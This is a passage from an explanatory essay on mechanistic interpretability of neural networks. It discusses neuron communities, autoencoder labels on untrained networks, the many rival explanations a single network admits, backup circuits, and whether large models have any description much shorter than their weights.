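For each prompt, they kept the five most influential neurons per layer. They then linked neurons that appeared together more often than chance would predict, and a standard program for finding clusters in networks divided the result into "communities" of at most 128 neurons. To pass as an explanation of a new prompt, a community had to meet three conditions in some set of layers:

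- Removing the community changes the prediction substantially.
- Removing all the other neurons in those layers, apart from a few that are influential on a large share of prompts, leaves the prediction nearly unchanged.
- Removing the community along with those other neurons changes the prediction substantially, which shows that the layers matter for this prompt at all.

One community of neurons makes the model predict a word that starts with a vowel after "an". It consists of six of the 86,016 neurons in six layers. After "Diagnostic services play an", the model's most likely next word is "essential", but without the six neurons it is "crucial". The researchers tested the neurons on 8,000 prompts ending in "an" and measured the change in the model's next-word probabilities with KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. Removing the six neurons gave a median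 of 4.99. Keeping them, along with four of the generally influential neurons, and removing all the others in those layers gave 0.053.

Removing any one of the six neurons made almost no difference because the other five compensated. Someone who tested neurons one at a time would have concluded that none mattered. Other communities depend more on individual neurons. In one that copies a name from earlier in the text, a single neuron produces much of the effect. It may work with induction heads, but the researchers did not test that.

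Shilov and colleagues found thousands of communities, which together pass the three tests in at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts. The share falls to 8.7% if one community has to account for at least four layers at once, and to 3.3% for at least twelve. When the researchers shuffled neurons between communities, the shuffled groups still passed on about 3% of prompts, so about 7 percentage points reflect real structure.

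Even for the prompts that pass, the explanation is partial. It covers what the neurons in certain layers contribute at the last token, but leaves out the attention heads and everything that happens at earlier positions. Identifying a community of neurons also doesn't show what algorithm they carry out. They may perform successive steps, or they may all push the output in the same direction, as the six neurons for "an" seem to do. The 10.3% is not an upper limit, though, because the method assigns each neuron to one group at a time and can miss a mechanism that is rare in the data or spread over several positions.

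This figure is hard to compare with the quarter of prompts for which attribution graphs gave satisfying insight, because Anthropic's researchers judged whole answers to prompts they had picked, while Shilov and colleagues applied an automatic test to ordinary text. The figure from Shilov and colleagues is the better guide to how much of a model's everyday behaviour small circuits explain, which so far is a small part.

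Many of the circuits found so far explain predictions that a table of n-grams would also get right. Common phrases such as "each other" made up 31% of the explained prompts, and suppressing a word the model would otherwise overuse made up another 20%. Formatting and grammar accounted for about a third, while retrieving information and calculating accounted for 2.9%. These categories are approximate because a language model sorted the communities by function.

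## Whether a mechanistic explanation is the right one and the only one

A mechanistic explanation can pass the usual tests and still be wrong. If removing a circuit changes the output, the circuit matters, and if keeping only that circuit preserves the output, the circuit is enough to produce it. But neither result shows that the researchers' account of what the circuit does is true, or that no other circuit would have passed the same tests. In an early example, the Clock formula partly fit the Pizza network, which uses a different algorithm.

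### Readable features in networks that have learned nothing

Researchers can check a method for finding meaning in a network by running it on a network that has none. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this for sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They replaced the trained weights of Pythia language models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with random numbers with the same mean and variance. They also used copies saved before the first training step. None of these networks can predict text. The researchers trained autoencoders on the networks' activations and had a language model label a sample of the dictionary items.

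To score a label, the language model is given passages with some tokens marked and must judge, using only the label, whether the marked tokens activate the item. For the largest Pythia model, labels from the random networks scored about as well as labels from the trained one. For the smallest models, labels from the trained network scored clearly higher. The usual measures of how well an autoencoder reconstructs the activations were also similar for trained and random networks.

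The label score does measure something. When the researchers fed the trained network fresh random numbers for every token, so that no word looked the same twice, the labels did little better than guessing. What the score seems to pick up in random networks is structure that was already in the text. Any one word is absent from most passages, and the network starts from the same list of numbers each time the word appears. Suppose a short list z records which few words or properties are present, and the columns of D are their directions, so that x = Dz. A layer of random weights W then gives:

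Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z

The directions have changed but z has not, so an autoencoder can still recover it. An item that fires on "dog" gets the correct label "dog", though the network has only passed the word on. Heap and colleagues found in toy models that random layers with a non-linear step can preserve this structure and perhaps strengthen it. They leave open whether preserving or strengthening matters more in the transformers.

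To find out what training adds, they measured how widely each item's activation spreads over different tokens:

H = −Σₜ pₜ log₂ pₜ

Here pₜ is the share of the item's total activation that falls on token t. An item that fires only on "dog" has H = 0, and one that fires equally on eight different tokens has H = 3. This entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained networks but stayed low in the random ones. So the features that depend most on training are probably those in later layers that fire on many different words with something in common. High entropy alone doesn't prove that a feature is abstract, because the network fed with random numbers had it too, so the item also needs an accurate label.

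Heap and colleagues claim that a high average label score can't show that autoencoders find something real in trained networks, not that autoencoders find nothing real. Experiments that change a network's output are less exposed to this problem. For example, turning up the Golden Gate Bridge feature made Claude talk about the bridge, and nobody could get that result from a network that produces gibberish.

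### Forty-five thousand explanations of one small network

An explanation that describes a trained network's computation may not be the only one. Statisticians call a model identifiable if, given the model's assumptions, the data allow only one value for its parameters. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable in a similar sense, with only one explanation of a given behaviour meeting a given set of criteria. They used networks small enough for a computer to check every candidate.

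Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates, including these two:

a XOR b = (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)

a XOR b = (a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

An explanation should identify the logic gates the network uses and the neurons that compute them. Some researchers look for one by finding a circuit first and then interpreting it. Méloux and colleagues followed this approach with every possible circuit in a network, deleting the rest of the network each time and checking whether the output was still right. For each circuit that passed, they listed every interpretation of its neurons as logic gates that matched the activations. They found 85 circuits with perfect accuracy and an average of 535.8 valid interpretations for each, or about 45,500 explanations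 in total.

A made-up network with three hidden neurons shows where such numbers come from. Its output is 0.4N₁ − 1.4N₂ − 0.6N₃ + 0.6, and any value above 0.5 counts as 1.

| Inputs a, b | N₁ = a + b | N₂ = max(0, a + b − 1) | N₃ = max(0, 1 − a − b) | Output | Output without N₁ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
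| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.8 |

N₁ is an OR gate if activations of 1 and 2 both count as "true", and an AND gate if only 2 does. Both readings are consistent with the rest of the network, because N₂ and N₃ already distinguish the cases. The circuit gets every answer right with or without N₁, so there are also two perfect circuits. Someone who preferred the simplest explanation would choose the smaller one, although the real network uses N₁.

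Other researchers start from an algorithm and look for it in the network, using interchange interventions to test the match. For example, the OR gate in the first formula gives 0 on the input (0, 0) and 1 on (0, 1). The experimenter runs the network on (0, 0) but copies in, from a run on (0, 1), the activations that supposedly represent the OR gate. According to the formula, the output should change from 0 to 1, and the experimenter checks whether the network's output does. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network and the algorithm agree. Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms and found 159 ways of locating them in the network with perfect accuracy. Both algorithms passed, so a researcher who had thought of only one of them would have reported success.

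Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first method, and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first method. In a bigger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These totals overstate the problem. A circuit and the same circuit with one harmless connection added count as two explanations. The researchers also allowed only logic gates as readings, and some of the conflict disappears without that restriction. In the made-up network, for example, we can say that N₁ counts how many inputs are 1 without choosing between OR and AND. A task with only two yes-or-no inputs also constrains a network very little. When the researchers trained one network on several gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added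 gates, up to four. A language model has to fit far more into its weights, so it may allow fewer rival readings.

Méloux and colleagues conclude that the field's current criteria don't guarantee a unique explanation, and that choosing the sparsest circuit won't fix this. They leave open whether researchers should want a unique explanation. One that lets researchers predict and control the network may be good enough for many purposes.

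### Backup routes

Language models can have several circuits for the same task. In one task that researchers often use, the model has to work out who receives something. After "Anna and Tom met, and Tom gave a key to", the next word should be "Anna". *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen et al., 2026) describes two circuits that both do this with perfect accuracy, although only 4.1% of their combined parts are in both.

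One reason is that networks contain backup mechanisms. In earlier work on the same task, Wang and colleagues found backup attention heads that take over when researchers remove the main ones. McGrath and colleagues found later layers making up for the loss of earlier ones, which they called the Hydra effect. Removing one part can therefore have little effect even though the network normally relies on it, as with the six neurons that promote a vowel after "an".

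*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) illustrates the problem with a network of two parts, A and B, which both copy the input X. The network outputs 1 if either part is 1. A circuit made of A alone reproduces this behaviour, and so does one made of B alone. They are the same size, so looking for the smallest circuit doesn't settle which is right. A further experiment shows that neither is. If A is set to 0 while X is 1, the whole network still outputs 1 because B is intact, but the circuit with only A outputs 0. Setting B to 0 instead rules out the circuit with only B, so the right circuit includes both parts. In a large network, the spare routes may operate only in some contexts, and nobody yet knows which experiments would be enough to expose them.

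Finding several circuits for the same task is less serious if they all do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, changing the inputs while keeping the task fixed gives circuits that look different but are interchangeable. If so, the search procedure is picking one of many equivalent circuits, and the underlying explanation may still be unique. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that varying the analyst's choices gives circuits that are not interchangeable. These results can both be right, because changing the inputs and changing the method of analysis are different experiments. But a researcher who finds a single circuit can't tell from that circuit alone whether the alternatives would be interchangeable with it.

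An explanation of one network may also fail for another that behaves identically. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) compares 30 small recurrent networks that all perfectly track whether the number of ones in the input so far is odd. The smallest group that carried the answer had two neurons in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in the remaining one.

### Eighteen neurons and The Lion King

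Cammarata's essay arguing that most neurons are readable includes an intervention on Qwen3-32B. The model answers a riddle about the Pride Lands, the setting of *The Lion King*, with "Scar", the villain. An attribution graph for the riddle contained a group of 18 neurons related to the film. Removing them changed the answer to "Simba", the hero, and lowered the probability of "Scar" to 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left that probability at 0.91.

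The comparison with random neurons shows that the group matters, but not whether four of the 18 would have been enough, whether a different group would have worked, or whether these neurons carry any information about the film. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied such questions in smaller models, with groups of 12 neurons. A group of that size has only 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all.

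The measure is the margin m, the score of the right answer minus the score of a chosen alternative. If m₀ is the margin before the intervention and m(S) the margin after intervening on a set of neurons S, the effect is:

effect(S) = (m₀ − m(S)) / m₀

An effect of 1 means a tie, and above 1 the model prefers the alternative.

In the first study, Qwen3-0.6B chose between two cities in ten questions about capitals. Setting the 12 selected neurons to zero lowered the margin between the two cities by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons made almost no difference. The effects of the individual neurons added up almost exactly to the effect of the group, and zeroing the group had a similar effect on ten new questions. By the usual standards, this looks like a circuit for capitals.

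Yavuz then replaced the neurons' activations with the values they take on other questions about capitals, and the margin hardly changed. The neurons have nearly the same activations whatever the question. Their typical size was 2.53, and they typically differed from their average by only 0.12. The model needs this steady signal to answer well, but there was no sign that the signal contains anything about Paris or Stockholm. Setting the neurons to zero removed the signal, which is why the same group seemed to work for every question.

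Zero ablation and replacement thus lead to opposite conclusions about the same 12 neurons. Zhang and Nanda had already shown that patching results depend on how the experimenter disturbs the network and measures the effect. *Explanation Multiplicity* also builds on work by Miller and colleagues, who found that a circuit's faithfulness score changes a great deal with seemingly minor choices about ablation.

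The second study used questions with an intermediate step, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" A model has to identify Simba before it can answer "Scar". For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and patched in their activations from a simpler question that asked only for the intermediate fact, in this case who the main character is. The model's answer then began with the intermediate fact in 9 of 11 cases for Qwen3-1.7B, 9 of 11 for Llama-3.2-1B and 8 of 10 for Gemma-3-1B. Patching random neurons never changed the preferred answer.

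These groups do depend on the question, since they worked on rephrased versions but had little effect on questions about other subjects. But patching all 12 neurons was rarely necessary. In the Lion King case, four were enough in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. When patching the full group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it in 3 of 10 cases for Qwen, 7 of 10 for Llama and 7 of 8 for Gemma. Such pairs appeared in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's original margin was small, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was large. When a model is close to changing its answer, a small effect is enough to change it, and many sets of neurons can produce one. Yavuz chose the dividing line between small and large margins after seeing some of the data, so this pattern needs confirmation.

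Part of the effect comes simply from disrupting the model's activations. Patching in activations from an unrelated two-step question also removed most of the margin, though less of it than the matching patch did. Without any intervention, these models answer only about half of the two-step questions correctly, and their typical mistake is to give the intermediate fact. A model whose second step fails for any reason is therefore likely to answer "Simba".

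The study is a single-author preprint that used at most 11 questions per model and one random group for each question. Yavuz identified the pairs of separate subsets from the margins, without checking what the model would write. The models are at least 18 times smaller than Qwen3-32B, and Yavuz did not test the original 18 neurons or claim to refute the result. The study does establish that the evidence reported for those neurons is compatible with several different accounts of what they do. An obvious next test would be to replace the neurons' activations with values from riddles about other films.

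### Several true explanations at once

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, would not expect a single explanation of a network. Biologists describe an animal in terms of organs, cells or molecules, and none of these is the only correct division. A part at one level, such as a firing neuron in a brain, has its own mechanism at the level below. Williams and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for their purpose.

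This is a good answer to part of the problem. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) makes a similar point formally, that a circuit can have many interpretations because each depends on a choice of level. The helix and the heuristics in language models' arithmetic may coexist in this way. But Méloux and colleagues anticipated this reply, and still found incompatible explanations after fixing both the purpose and the kind of simplification. "N₁ is an OR gate" and "N₁ is an AND gate" are claims at the same level, and calling them two perspectives doesn't help someone predict what happens when N₁ changes.

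Stricter standards would exclude many of the rivals. Under Ayonrinde and Jaburi's explanatory faithfulness, an account has to match the activations at each layer, so "N₁ adds the inputs" is a better explanation than either gate. Méloux and colleagues look to causal abstraction, which requires an explanation to account for all of the network's lower-level states, and requires anyone who leaves a part out to show by intervention that it makes no difference. *Certified Circuits* (2026) also requires stability, because swapping the examples used to find a circuit for equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit. Yavuz asks for replacement values from comparable inputs alongside random neurons, and for a report of how many subsets of each size are enough.

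None of these takes much effort for a small circuit. For a whole model, a stricter explanation is harder to keep short. As it accounts for more of the model's states, it comes closer to restating the weights, which is a perfect interpretation only in the trivial sense that any circuit perfectly interprets itself.

Non-uniqueness matters least when mechanistic descriptions are used as tools. An engineer who wants to change an answer can use any group of neurons that reliably changes it. Disabling a behaviour is harder, because the engineer has to find every backup route that could produce it.

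If two incompatible mechanistic accounts of why a network does what it does pass every agreed test, researchers have no grounds for accepting either as the explanation. This is less of a problem if the two accounts turn out to be interchangeable, or if a further experiment can tell them apart, as one did for the Clock and Pizza algorithms for modular addition.

Trust suffers most, because two explanations that agree on every tested input can make different predictions for the next one. *Explanation Multiplicity* varies seven choices that an analyst could defend and traces their effect on a statement written for a regulator. It finds that the circuit evidence does not hold up when these choices change, so what a company reports about its model's workings could depend on which reasonable analyst it hired.

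## Whether anything simpler than the weights is there to be found

Stricter tests can rule out false explanations of a network, but they cannot help researchers find a short one if none exists. Researchers who disagree about whether short explanations exist accept most of the same results, but draw different conclusions from them about networks nobody has explained yet.

### The case for hidden simplicity

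The optimists' argument rests on four premises:

- A trained network gives good answers on inputs it never met in training, so it must have found structure in the data.
- Different networks develop the same features, so those features are not accidents of one training run.
- Networks have often looked unreadable because the tools for reading them were poor.
- Each part that researchers explain narrows down what the connected parts can be doing.

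If all this is true, the optimists say, simpler and more principled descriptions exist and researchers should go and find them.

If a network does well on new inputs, some description of what it does must be shorter than a list of every input and output, but that description may still be too long for a person to use. The network that adds modulo 113 is the ideal case, because one trigonometric formula replaces a table of 12,769 answers. A network can also generalise by learning a huge number of narrow regularities. For example, "tyres are usually black" holds for millions of tyres the network has never encountered, but doesn't apply to other objects. A network with ten million such regularities would do well on new inputs, and at ten words each they would take 100 million words to write down.

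There is good evidence that features recur across networks trained on simple tasks. Curve detectors, for example, recur across vision models. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers from different random starts to pick the largest of four numbers, and all of them used the same method. But the Clock and Pizza networks learned different algorithms for the same sums, and sparse autoencoders trained on the same data find largely different features. Where features do recur, researchers can reuse their description of one network for others, but that description is no shorter.

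Better tools have certainly made the parts of networks easier to read. Chris Olah wrote in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that a year earlier he would have called superposition the most important open problem, but researchers had since made so much progress on it that he listed five further hurdles. Better tools also explain part of the rise in Cammarata's count of readable neurons in GPT-2 XL. However, a network with perfectly readable parts could still need a very long description.

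The remaining premise, that each explained part constrains the rest, can be put in terms of length. For two parts A and B:

length(A and B) = length(A) + length(B, given A)

InceptionV1's curve detectors can be described much more simply than by listing their weights, because those weights are rotated versions of one pattern. But knowing that one neuron in a language model responds to Colorado doesn't help anyone work out that another responds to the Titanic. So simpler descriptions exist for families of related parts, but nobody knows how much of a large model belongs to such families.

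### "Giant inscrutable matrices"

The best-known complaint about opacity comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote in *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's site, that nobody knows what goes on inside the "giant inscrutable matrices" of numbers that make up modern AI. He doesn't think the difficulty has to be permanent. He points out that most neural networks used the S-shaped sigmoid function for decades, until researchers discovered that a simpler function, which turns negative values into zero, works better. He imagines a textbook from the future full of such simple solutions, and fears that people won't find them in time.

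Yudkowsky and others have also suggested that, since the matrices are unintelligible, engineers should look for a more legible way to build AI. The pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn disputed this inference in the 2023 essay *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, arguing that every known general intelligence consists of a massive number of simple connected units. Programmers spent decades designing systems for translation or image recognition by hand, and neural networks overtook them within a few years. Among systems built from many simple units, matrices are probably the easiest to study. A computer carries out their operations in step, and researchers can read any number in them, whereas the neurons in a brain fire at different times and even one connection is hard to measure.

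1a3orn's main point is that the complexity comes from what people write about, which includes things that exist, things that might exist and things that could not. Any model that predicts text as well as GPT-4 must encode much of that, so 1a3orn expects it to be hard to interpret at first, whatever it is made of.

This argument is persuasive about what a system knows, but less so about how it decides. One can imagine a system that stores an enormous number of facts but has short, separate rules for choosing what to do, and those rules are what people worried about safety most want to read. Language models don't have this separation. Nobody has built an equally capable system that does, so we don't know whether one is possible.

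A network can also have a readable equivalent that is useless in practice. Any network whose neurons turn negative values into zero can be rewritten as a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions that produces exactly the same outputs. Each question is easy to follow, but n neurons can be on or off in up to 2ⁿ combinations, so a network with only 30 neurons might need a tree with about a billion branches. No one could have found that tree without first training the network.

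1a3orn, who is not pessimistic about understanding networks, compares their weights to the tables of planetary positions that Tycho Brahe compiled around 1600. An astronomer might have called those tables inscrutable, yet Kepler used them to discover his laws. But planets happen to follow short laws, and the comparison only holds if networks do too, which is the point to be proved. Records don't always lead to simple predictions, since people have also kept weather records for centuries and forecasting still takes a supercomputer.

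### A recipe in place of a description

If a trained network's complexity comes from the world, the network may have no short description. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) makes this case by comparing a network with the program that trains it. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Students can understand those lines, but nobody understands the millions of weights that training produces.

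They argue that understanding requires a compact description, at least for people as they are now. In their view, a network that performs well in a complicated world must contain a great deal of information about that world, most of which cannot be compressed. They conclude that the compact descriptions available are of the network's architecture, its objective (what training rewards) and its learning rule.

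Lillicrap and Kording illustrate compressibility with two games. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody knows a short set of rules for playing Go well. Lillicrap and Kording put the number of reasonably probable Go games at around 10¹⁶⁰⁰, so a fact that rules out half of them leaves about 10¹⁵⁹⁹·⁷ and is almost useless.

But the number of games is weak evidence. In Nim, players take counters from heaps, and one short rule gives the winning move however many heaps there are. The stronger claim is that useful rules for Go have a heavy tail, so that after any small number of them, the rest still matter a lot. Suppose a task involves a million rules, and the kth most useful rule is worth 1/k as much as the first. Then the top 100 rules provide 36% of the total value and the top 10,000 provide 68%, with the remaining 32% spread over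 the other 990,000. If each rule were instead worth half as much as the one before, the top ten would provide 99.9%.

Everyday knowledge looks like the heavy-tailed case. Lillicrap and Kording's example is balloons, which are made of rubber or foil, are often held by children or clowns, and are red in a famous song. No principle implies these facts, and adults know similar things about perhaps 30,000 kinds of object. When they wrote, engineering evidence supported the same view. Researchers had tried to shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, but could not readily get them below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and even the shrunken networks were not readable.

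Lillicrap and Kording also say they would change their minds if an intermediate language let programmers write a powerful image recogniser without training it. Cammarata and colleagues later did this for one small part of InceptionV1 by setting the weights of a curve detector by hand. Nobody has done the same for a beagle detector, but the partial success suggests that a network contains both procedures, such as finding curves or copying an earlier word, and facts, such as what balloons are made of. The argument from balloons applies to the facts. A good account of a network could explain its procedures, including how it stores and retrieves facts, without listing the facts themselves.

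That defence works only if the network keeps its procedures and facts reasonably separate. There is little evidence that it does. Shone and Dunlap found that facts in Llama were spread over many neurons rather than each stored in its own place.

Together with the training data and the random starting weights, the recipe is in principle a complete description of the network, since anyone could run it and get the same weights. But the data make that description far from short, and nobody could have learned from reading the recipe for a modular adder that the trained network would use the Pizza algorithm. Lillicrap and Kording value recipes because an engineer can alter them to solve new problems. They concede that people may one day understand a network trained on ImageNet, and suggest that researchers also look for a proof that such understanding is impossible.

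### Comparisons with the weather

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott reach a similar conclusion from the study of complex systems in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They describe such systems as huge numbers of components joined by many weak, nonlinear connections. Meteorologists don't forecast rain by tracing molecules, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott think AI researchers should likewise start from high-level patterns. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could tell whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved ages ago.

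Lillicrap and Kording, who share much of this pessimism, give a reason to distrust the comparison with gases. Temperature and pressure summarise a gas well because its atoms are identical, interchangeable and quick to lose any trace of their past. Each neuron in a brain may be unique and carry the effects of a lifetime, and much the same is true of neurons in a trained network. This difference weakens the case for expecting either a neat mid-level account of the mechanism or high-level summaries that work as well as they do for gases.

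So the case for working from the top down needs its own evidence. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers, and they take this to suggest that the overall organisation matters more than the parts. But backup routes like those found in circuit studies are also mechanisms, and they would produce the same result.

Their most quoted point is that the weights of a frontier model fill terabytes and a paragraph fills less than a kilobyte, so if a paragraph captured the model, engineers could presumably replace the model with something far smaller. This is right, but hardly anyone needs the whole explanation to fit in a paragraph. A terabyte is a billion kilobytes, so an explanation could be much longer than a paragraph and still be much smaller than the weights. The technical manuals for an airliner run to many thousands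 of pages, and engineers use them by looking up the part they need.

The more serious problem is that a short explanation covers the common cases and drops the rare ones, which are often the dangerous ones. Hendrycks and Hiscott give two examples of this failure. In a 2021 study, the sentences that most activated a neuron in the language model BERT seemed to share a clear theme, but the theme disappeared when the researchers used a different collection of text. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, that handled one task. When they slightly changed the format of the questions, those parts accounted for the model's answers less well.

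Dean Ball's newsletter essay *On AI "Black Boxes"* describes an argument by the physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram. A process is computationally irreducible if predicting its outcome takes at least as much computation as running it. Wolfram thinks training finds whatever processes work, including irreducible ones, and that forcing networks to be understandable would make them less capable.

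A short description of a language model might exist and still be little help in predicting what the model will do, because the process it describes could be irreducible. Some of Wolfram's own examples of irreducibility are grids of cells that change colour by a one-line rule, and nobody knows a shortcut for predicting them. But training doesn't always produce irreducible processes, since the modular adder has a shortcut that a person can work out by hand. Irreducibility is also only a problem for claims about every input, which safety guarantees require, because running the network answers a question about a single input with little computation.

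### Nine million words of labels

A rough calculation shows how far readable parts are from a short description. GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, has 307,200 neurons. Suppose researchers manage to write a perfect label of 15 words for each neuron's positive activations and another for its negative ones:

307,200 × 2 × 15 ≈ 9.2 million words

Someone who reads 250 words a minute would need about 614 hours, or 15 working weeks, to read two labels for each neuron. The neurons in this model barely use their negative side, so one label each may be enough, which would halve the reading time.

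The neuron labels total 9.2 million words, which take up about 55 megabytes at six bytes a word, while the model's 1.5 billion weights take up about 3,000 megabytes at two bytes each. Judged by size, the labels are already a success, but they leave out how the neurons affect one another.

The model has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons, which makes about 46 billion pairs in which one neuron could influence another in a later layer. If only ten connections per neuron matter and each takes five words to describe, they add 15 million words to the description, not counting the attention heads. The total would be much smaller if most neurons belonged to families that one sentence could cover, as the curve detectors do. Otherwise, people could read the description, but nobody could keep all of it in mind.

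How long a description has to be depends on how much of the network's performance it must reproduce. A description the length of a pamphlet might let a simple program predict text a little better than word counts do, and one the size of a library might let it do nearly as well as GPT-2 XL. To assess a claim that a network is simple, we need to know how much of its performance a description of a given length would reproduce. Hardly anyone has measured this for a language model.

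The numbers get worse if the right parts are features found by a sparse autoencoder. In *Circuits Updates*, Olah discusses a dictionary of 13 million features for Claude. It included some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude also had information about small coffee shops and street intersections. Olah guessed that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, so a full dictionary would need at least a hundred times as many features, or more than a billion. Claude also had information about Olah himself, but his team was far from finding a feature for him.

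Rare features take a lot of data to find because the autoencoder has to be trained on repeated examples of each one. If a feature is active once in ten billion tokens, collecting 100 examples takes a trillion tokens. Olah therefore compared the rarest features to dark matter, which astronomers could infer but not observe. They might be the vast majority of features, though each matters little because it is rarely active. He left open whether a much more efficient method could find them.

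This argument depends on what counts as a part. If Cammarata is right that neurons are the parts to read, none of them can be too rare to list, because a model has a fixed number of neurons. But Claude's knowledge of the coffee shops would then have to lie in combinations of neurons, which a list of neurons doesn't include.

### Shorter proofs from better understanding

Gross and colleagues found a way to measure the trade-off between length and accuracy. They turned explanations of a network into mathematical proofs that the network gets at least a certain share of its answers right. A good explanation should make the proof shorter, because it shows which cases don't need checking.

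Each of their 151 transformers receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. On average, the networks got 99.92% of the 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs right. Each network has one attention head and no neurons. The head gives each number about 3.44 times as much weight as the number one below it, then copies the numbers in proportion to their weights. Given 49, 49, 49 and 50, it puts 3.44/(3.44 + 3), or 53%, of its weight on the 50, so even in this hard case the right answer gets slightly more weight than the three 49s combined.

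The most obvious proof runs the network on every input. A shorter one uses the fact that the head's output is a weighted average. Suppose the last number is 20, the largest is 50, and the other places hold a 10 and a 30. The network must answer correctly if it does so for every simpler way of filling those places, such as with only 10s or only 30s. The proof therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers. Still shorter proofs use the rest of the explanation, such as the fact that the head's preference for large numbers hardly depends on which number comes last.

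| What the proof uses | Calculations needed | Accuracy it guarantees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (checks every input) | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| The network's division into separate paths | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Most of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without knowing which components barely vary | 2 million | 34.9% |

The last two rows are good evidence that understanding helps. The two proofs need about the same amount of calculation, but the one that uses an extra fact about the mechanism guarantees twice as much. Gross and colleagues also compared networks that fit one simplified part of the explanation to different degrees, and found that a closer fit tended to come with a stronger guarantee.

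But the shortest proofs give weak guarantees. The networks are right 99.9% of the time, while a proof based on most of the explanation can guarantee only 70% accuracy. The gap arises because a proof must allow for every unexplained remainder taking its worst possible value, with all of them pushing in the same harmful direction. A hundred errors of size 1 can add up to 100 in the worst case, but if their signs are random, the total is typically around 10. Replacing each of several weight matrices with a simple approximation gave a worst-case error orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the proof guaranteed practically nothing.

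Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases such errors just happen to cancel, and that no short explanation exists for why they don't build up. This is the opacity argument on a small scale, inside a network whose main algorithm is fully understood. They suggest settling for estimates of what typically happens instead of strict guarantees. The finished description would then be partly mechanistic and partly statistical, with an algorithm for the main computation and averages for the noise.

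The experiment has limits. The network is tiny, checking every input was feasible, and the researchers say the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insight. But *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for scoring any mechanistic explanation on both accuracy and simplicity, and cites further papers on it from 2024 and 2025.

### Training a network to be simpler

Other researchers have tried to change the trade-off by training networks that are easier to describe. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained, so each neuron had only a few connections.

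The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether a single or a double quotation mark should close a piece of text. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do it with everything else fixed at its average activation. At any given level of performance on the task, these circuits were about 16 times smaller in a sparse model than in a dense one that predicted code equally well.

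The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron is active on either kind of mark, and another is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark, then copies the mark's type to the end of the text. Deleting the circuit ruins the model's performance on the task.

Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far and treats a high average as a sign of a list within a list. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give 0.05, less than the 0.1 that one bracket gives among 10. The researchers predicted that the model would get very long nested lists wrong, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, so the explanation carried over to networks that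 had not been made sparse.

These results bear on 1a3orn's claim about the domain. The sparse and dense models learned from the same kind of text and predicted it equally well, but the sparse model was much easier to read. The form of a network evidently affects how readable it is, at least for simple tasks. However, Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, and they don't expect anyone to build a frontier model this way.

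If the total number of weights, N, grows while the number of non-zero weights, n, stays fixed, the model becomes both more capable and easier to interpret. Its description gets only slightly longer, because recording which weights are non-zero takes roughly n × log₂N bits. With ten million non-zero weights, going from 10 billion total weights to 100 billion adds only about 10% to that record. But keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights has been difficult.

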